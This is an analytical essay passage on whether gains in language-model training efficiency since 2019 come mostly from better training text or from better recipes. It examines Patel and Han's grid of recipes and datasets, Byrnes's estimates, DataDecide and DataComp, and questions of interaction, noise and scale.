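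These contests isolate how efficiently a method uses data, and their results can't be turned into halving times. A method that uses 100 times the compute to learn a little more from each page scores worse on the usual measure of algorithmic progress, which counts only compute. It might still be very valuable to a developer who has run out of good text.

ImageNet resembles each contest in one way. Models went over a small, fixed dataset many times, as in Slowrun, but Hernandez and Brown counted the compute, as in the speedrun. Language-model developers have mostly worked under the speedrun's conditions, with more text than they had the compute to use.

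### Could it be less than 10-fold since 2018?

The lowest estimate of progress in the core algorithms comes from Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses that changes to architectures, optimisers, tokenisers and the like have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018. That is about 30% a year. Byrnes relies heavily on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five other well-known changes, and 2 for tricks that the experiments left out, which multiply to about 9.

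Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, first guessed 3 to 5. Byrnes raised the estimate to 10 after commenters objected that the experiments didn't cover refinements in DeepSeek-V3's version of mixture-of-experts. The estimate excludes techniques that let models handle long documents, because Byrnes couldn't find a way to quantify them.

This is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year. Amodei started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.68-fold a year, and thought the pace had probably sped up a lot since. Byrnes takes him to mean a total gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, and suspects that much of it is double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips but find them hard to connect, so that it can use only 40% of their capacity instead of 60%. If its engineers then get back to 60%,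 they may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider has already counted that gain as extra compute. Some of Byrnes's readers replied that Amodei may have meant 4-fold only as the current rate, with slower progress before. Byrnes doubts that this would change the total much.

The speedrun's 30-fold gain by early 2026 is at least three times what Byrnes's estimate allows. Byrnes would attribute some of it to optimisation for one particular set-up, which eventually hits a ceiling, and the students' account of the tuning supports this. But Gundlach found that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, so more efficient chip use, which has a ceiling, explains little of it. A 10-fold limit looks too low for small models, and nobody has run a comparable contest at the scale of a leading model.

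As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a recent language model by Karpathy. It matches the largest GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes splits the roughly 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisations and 8 for better data. If we leave out hardware and optimisations, data would account for 56% of the remaining gain on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes guessed these factors, choosing them to multiply to 600, and the one for data is among the least certain. Gundlach, who also looked at reproductions of GPT-2 trained on newer text, estimates that the quality of that text gives only a 2- to 4-fold gain.

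## What happens when the text changes and the training recipe does not?

For small language models, newer text has reduced the compute needed more than newer recipes have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined recipes and text collections from seven successive years. Moving from 2019 text to 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the same change in recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The recipe gain averages 1.24-fold a year, well below ImageNet's 1.68-fold. But changing both text and recipe gave a much smaller gain than the product of the two separate gains, so data's share of the total could be anything from about half to nine tenths.

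### Seven recipes and seven collections

The experiment resembles the one Millidge proposed but uses seven years instead of two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one openly published recipe and one public text dataset. The first recipe is GPT-2's and the last is OLMo-2's, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over those years researchers changed the optimiser, the encoding of word positions, the normalisation, the activation function and the initial parameter values, among other things.

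The text changed at least as much. OpenWebText, from 2019, imitates GPT-2's training data. It contains only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens after filtering. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on crawls of the whole web and uses far more sophisticated filtering. One such method is to train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

Seven recipes and seven collections make 49 pairs. Patel and Han trained models at several budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. This budget is slightly more compute than the speedrun's baseline used and 1/84,000 of what the largest Llama 2 model used.

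They scored the models with OLMES, an average over ten fairly easy sets of questions, because loss on one fixed text would depend on how closely each training collection resembled that text. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of training text, uses the same suite and lists the ten sets. They include MMLU, two sets of school science questions called ARC, and several tests of everyday common sense such as HellaSwag.

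| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total saving | Annual factor | Log rate | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.0-fold | 1.51 | 0.41 | 20 |
| Recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24 | 0.22 | 38 |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57 | 0.45 | 18 |

The annual factors and the savings of 12.0 and 3.7 come from Patel and Han. The 15 is 1.57 to the sixth power, and the last two columns follow from the annual factors.

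Patel and Han summarize the result by saying that 3.24 times more of the efficiency gain came from data than from models. They get this figure by dividing 12.0 by 3.7, but that ratio doesn't compare shares of the gain, and it depends on the length of the period. At the same yearly rates, the ratio would be 1.8 after three years and 10.5 after twelve. Log rates are a better measure, and by that measure text improved 1.9 times as fast as recipes.

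### 44-fold or 15-fold?

If text and recipe didn't interact, changing both should save 12.0 × 3.7, or 44-fold. The joint rate, which Patel and Han measured instead of multiplying the other two, gives only a third of that. So somebody who wants to know data's share has to decide where the missing factor of 3 belongs. Patel and Han don't calculate a share, but their figures allow it:

| Which change comes first | Credited to text | Credited to recipe | Data share of the log gain |
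|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.0-fold | 1.25-fold | 92% |
| Recipe | 4.0-fold | 3.7-fold | 52% |
| Average of the two orders | | | 72% |

The table is based on the assumption that each separate gain starts from 2019, so 12.0 is the gain from new text under GPT-2's recipe and 3.7 is the gain from a new recipe on OpenWebText. Text and recipe would then be substitutes, since improving one makes improving the other less useful. However, Patel and Han read their multipliers off a reference curve at 10¹⁹ FLOP and don't say which text or recipe they used for that curve. If they measured each gain with the other factor at its 2025 version, text and recipe would be complements. The two shares would still be 52% and 92%, but with the orders exchanged, so the range is more reliable than any conclusion about whether new recipes need new text.

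Part of the shortfall might have nothing to do with interaction. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain from a new method as a function f(C), such that the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one does with C. A multiplier like 12.0 is the value of this function at a single budget. Two gains combine as

f(both, C) = f(text, C) × f(recipe, C / f(text, C))

where the second gain is measured on the new text. At C = 10¹⁹ FLOP, new text leaves a budget of only 8 × 10¹⁷, and that is where the recipe's gain has to be evaluated. If new recipes save less in short runs, multiplying two values that both belong to 10¹⁹ FLOP gives too large a product, even if recipes work equally well on any text.

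Patel and Han consider the gains mostly independent because a linear model, which adds a contribution from the recipe to one from the text, explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. But an additive model can fit this well even when the interaction is large. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the four corners of the grid would be 0 for the old pair, 1.31 for the new recipe alone, 2.48 for the new text alone and 2.71 for both. Adding the separate gains overshoots the last corner by 1.09, which is the whole factor of 3. Yet the best additive model explains 94% of the variance in these four numbers, because the text makes so much difference by itself.

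The shortfall could also be noise. Patel and Han repeated some runs with different random seeds, but each cell of their grid comes from a single run. Magnusson and colleagues, who trained much larger models, found that the standard deviation between repeated runs could reach 2 percentage points on most tasks. Averaging ten tasks should reduce this variation, but compute savings are very sensitive to the remaining error. If doubling the compute added 1.5 points to the OLMES score, an error of 2.4 points would turn a 44-fold saving into a 15-fold one.

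### Small models and easy questions

Patel and Han suspect that text quality matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so anything useless it learns crowds out something useful. A large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves so few pages that a large training run would have to repeat them dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than training on a bigger collection of lower average quality. Leading developers train their models on up to 100 times more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so they would run out of strictly filtered pages even sooner.

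*DataDecide* gives some evidence of how well comparisons of text using small models predict results for larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. At each size they used the same architecture and training settings for every collection, so only the text and random seeds differed. When they ranked the collections using 150-million-parameter models, they correctly picked the better of two collections for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a 150-million-parameter model took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, close to Patel and Han's largest budget, and training a billion-parameter model took about 44 times as much.

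So the text that works better at Patel and Han's scale usually still works better at a somewhat larger one. But we can't tell from a ranking whether the saving stays at 12-fold, and all the models in *DataDecide* are far smaller than leading models. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small models, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than a ranking at one size.

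The choice of questions matters as well. Differences between collections on the easier of the two ARC sets were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the final models took. HellaSwag and two other common-sense tests were uninformative until the compute passed a threshold, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was barely informative at any size. The tests that first reveal differences in small models are therefore probably those closest to a school science lesson. Newer collections are well suited to these tests because several of them select for educational pages, so part of the 12-fold saving may reflect only that resemblance.

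An easy improvement would be to score each model by the probability it assigns to the right answer, instead of by how often it ranks that answer first. Magnusson and colleagues found that with such scores, 0.01% of the compute was enough to predict more than 80% of comparisons on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. This would reduce the noise in an experiment like Patel and Han's, but the questions would still resemble the text just as closely.

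Patel and Han also did little tuning, and developers had chosen many of the settings for models far larger than these. With careful tuning at almost the same scale, speedrun entrants reached a 30-fold gain by early 2026. OLMo-2 is also a dense model, meaning it uses its whole network for every token. If we multiply 3.7 by the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues allow for mixture-of-experts models, or by Byrnes's factor of 3, the recipe gain becomes 7- to 11-fold, or a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 a year.

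The largest omission on the data side is synthetic text, which laboratories use widely. Patel and Han call its value a crucial question but didn't test it.

The results also don't describe the current pace of progress. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The models differ in compute, training text and recipe, so the acceleration could come from any of the three.

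### GPT-2 again, on newer text

Reproductions of GPT-2 provide a second, rougher estimate of how much newer text reduces the number of training tokens needed. Karpathy believes that OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. Using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, Karpathy matched that model's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion. For the smallest GPT-2, fewer than 10 billion were enough. If OpenAI trained every size on the same number of tokens, which Gundlach thinks plausible, the reproductions used 3 to 4 times fewer tokens for the large model and about 10 times fewer for the small one.

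Gundlach's estimate for quality alone is lower, at 2- to 4-fold, because it accounts for OpenAI training on its text perhaps ten times, whereas the reproductions mostly used theirs once. Karpathy also split compute between model size and text more efficiently than OpenAI did. All these figures are shaky, because the number of passes is uncertain by a factor of about 3, and FineWeb-Edu may simply suit HellaSwag.

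Repetition can't easily explain Patel and Han's 12-fold gain. A run of 5.8 billion tokens is smaller than OpenWebText's 9 billion, so if they divided their compute in the usual way, even the models trained on 2019 text rarely trained on the same page twice. Their estimate for text itself is therefore well above Gundlach's. Their newest collection is more recent than FineWeb-Edu, and OLMES covers nine tests besides HellaSwag, but it isn't clear that either explains the difference.

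Gundlach's figures give data a much smaller share, mostly because the estimated gain from recipes is larger. Gundlach puts the gain from recipes at 30-fold, the speedrun's figure, and the gain from everything to do with data, including repetition, at about 10-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data then accounts for 40% of the total, or 17 to 29% if only data quality counts. Replacing the 10 with Patel and Han's 12 raises the 40% only to 42%, but replacing the 30 with their 3.7 raises it to 64%. The dispute over whether progress comes mostly from data therefore depends heavily on how good a modern recipe is for a small model. The two sides measured this with very different recipes. Gundlach relied on one that volunteers tuned for this exact scale, while Patel and Han used one that researchers designed for bigger models.

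What does quality mean in these comparisons? Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, try to give it a number. They add a term Q to the Chinchilla law, equal to 1 for perfectly clean text and lower for corrupted text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

They then deliberately damaged text at seven levels, with three amounts of data, and found that loss changed predictably with Q and that models tolerated moderate damage fairly well. As motivation, they use an older result from learning theory. If a share η of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, D examples are worth only D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. By this rule, a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong for one clean example to be worth four noisy ones.

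Newer collections probably save so much because they contain more pages from which a model can learn what the tests cover. The comparison with yes-or-no labels suggests that removing errors is not the reason, although web text isn't a list of such labels. Pages that Reddit users recommended in 2019 were also hardly full of random mistakes. A single Q cannot represent how well a collection suits different tests, since the same collection would need a high Q for a science exam and a lower one for predicting ordinary conversation.

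Newer text isn't always better, either. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment, compares three families of models, each trained at several sizes. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same HellaSwag scores as two families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute, even though it followed the less efficient Kaplan rule for model size. According to the comment, the Gopher paper describes no algorithm that would explain this. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were trained on the Pile, a public collection, and Gopher on a collection DeepMind assembled itself. The difference in text is therefore the most obvious explanation, although nobody trained Gopher on the Pile to check.

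If text was the cause, private collections in 2021 were already much better than a public one still in use in 2023. Patel and Han's yearly rate of 1.51 applies to public text. A laboratory that had good text early would have gained less from improvements in text in later years, so its data progress from 2019 to 2025 could have been slower than the public rate.

### Contests with the recipe locked

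Some benchmarks reverse ImageNet's rules by fixing the training code and letting entrants change the data. The main one for language models is DataComp-LM, which provides 240 trillion tokens of web text. An entrant either filters this pool or mixes in text from elsewhere, trains a model with the standard code and settings for the chosen scale, and tests it on 53 tasks. Any difference between two entries at the same scale must come from the text. DataComp-LM's own filtered collection became one of the main sources of text for *DataDecide*, where Magnusson and colleagues compared several more strictly filtered versions of it and blends with an older collection.

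The older contest, DataComp, is about images, and it shows that vision models do benefit from better data. If they didn't, we could learn little from ImageNet's fixed training set about what fixing it removes. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) collected 12.8 billion pairs of web images and captions, and trained CLIP models on different selections from them. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced, learns to match pictures with captions. It can then classify ImageNet's photographs by comparing each one with the names of the classes, without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

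| Training data | Image-caption pairs | Model | Compute (10²¹ operations) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's private set | 0.4 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 | 75.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | ViT-L/14 | 1.1 | 79.2% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | ViT-H/14 | 6.5 | 78.0% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | ViT-g/14 | 9.9 | 78.5% |

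(The operations here are multiply-accumulates, each of which counts as two FLOP.)

The first four rows use the same model, training procedure and amount of compute, but their accuracies differ by 6.4 points. The model trained on DataComp-1B also beats a model trained on LAION-2B that used nine times as much compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 16 months, a ninefold reduction would take more than four years. Such gains were missing on ImageNet because the rules kept the training pictures the same, so their absence doesn't mean that pictures don't matter.

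Dataset size explains almost none of this. LAION-2B has nearly six times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M, but training on it with the same compute raises the score by only 0.3 points, and DataComp-1B is smaller than LAION-2B. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for ImageNet, which measures data by the number of images, would rank these datasets in the wrong order. This gives more reason to suspect that their nine-month halving time, which includes models trained on extra data, partly reflects better images.

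However, Gadre and colleagues selected pictures to look like the ImageNet test, and this affected their gains. They combined two filters. One kept pairs whose image and caption matched well according to an OpenAI CLIP model, which had learned from OpenAI's private pictures. The other sorted the pool into 100,000 groups of similar images and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training photographs. Compared with the unfiltered pool, accuracy rose by 6.9 points on ImageNet but by 4.2 on average over 38 tests. The older LAION filter did better on tasks that involve finding the right picture or caption. If better text for language models works in a similar way, its value should also depend a good deal on the test.

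DataComp also bears on Patel and Han's suspicion that large models care less about filtering. Gadre and colleagues ran the contest at four scales, increasing the model and the compute together:

| Scale | Compute (operations) | No filter | Best filter | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5% | 5.1% | 0.74 |
| Medium | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.6% | 29.7% | 0.68 |
| Large | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 45.9% | 63.1% | 0.70 |
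| Extra large | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 72.3% | 79.2% | 0.38 |

The log-odds of an accuracy p, ln(p/(1 − p)), account for points becoming harder to gain near 100%. By this measure, filtering helped about equally at the three smaller scales and roughly half as much at the largest. The drop fits the suspicion, but it appears at only one of the four scales. Filtering can still greatly reduce the compute needed. An unfiltered model would need about ten times as much compute to match the filtered one at the second-largest scale, based on interpolation between the two largest scales.

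DataComp only partly addresses whether good data needs a matching recipe. Gadre and colleagues swapped the vision model for two smaller ones, and DataComp-1B still beat the LAION-2B and OpenAI collections. Changing the batch size or the number of training steps hardly affected the ranking of data selections. But all these models are vision transformers trained the same way, so they differ much less than the recipes of 2019 and 2025 do.

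### A recipe rate below ImageNet's

Comparing ImageNet with language models assumes that algorithms improved equally fast in both. Patel and Han's recipes halved the compute needed every 38 months, compared with every 16 months for ImageNet. On a logarithmic scale, that is 42% of ImageNet's pace.

Their experiment has both a total rate and a recipe rate, so we can use it to check the formula directly. Suppose we knew only that small language models improved 1.57-fold a year in total, and used ImageNet's 1.68 as the control. The log rates are 0.45 and 0.52, so the formula gives a data share of 1 − 0.52/0.45, or −15%. The measured share is at least 52%. Because ImageNet's rate was higher than the combined rate for text and recipes, we would have wrongly concluded that the text contributed nothing.

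For language models as a whole, the correction goes the other way. Data's share of the eight-month rate was 50% with ImageNet as the control, and it rises to 79% with a 38-month halving time for recipes. But the 79% doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the eight-month rate comes from models of many sizes, and the gains from transformers and the Chinchilla correction grow with scale. Patel and Han's models start from a transformer and stay small. Changing text and recipe together gave them a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, about 43% of the eight-month rate in logarithms. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind the usual estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten, so some of the remaining 57% or so may not be progress at all.

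There are also reasons to think 1.24 is too low a rate for algorithms. Hernandez and Brown drew their trend through networks that set a record for efficiency, while Patel and Han took one recipe per year whether or not it was the best available for a small model. Patel and Han's period also begins after the transformer was introduced. The speedrun, which likewise starts from GPT-2's design, gives 1.6 to 1.8 a year depending on the record used. But Byrnes's guess of less than 10-fold since 2018 is about 1.3 a year, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply about 1.3 for 2019 to 2023. Both figures are much closer to Patel and Han's than to ImageNet's, but they aren't independent, because Byrnes relied heavily on those experiments.

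Patel and Han argue that most work on recipes was mainly meant to keep larger models trainable, not to save compute. As models grew, training tended to break down: gradients exploded or vanished, memory ran out, or a run became too slow to finish. Researchers changed the normalisation and the starting values to keep training stable, and wrote faster code for attention so that long texts would fit. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the old recipe works well enough that such changes save little, but with a million times that compute it might fail completely. The saving would then be infinite, as it is for AlexNet at an accuracy it can never reach, and no experiment with small models would detect it.
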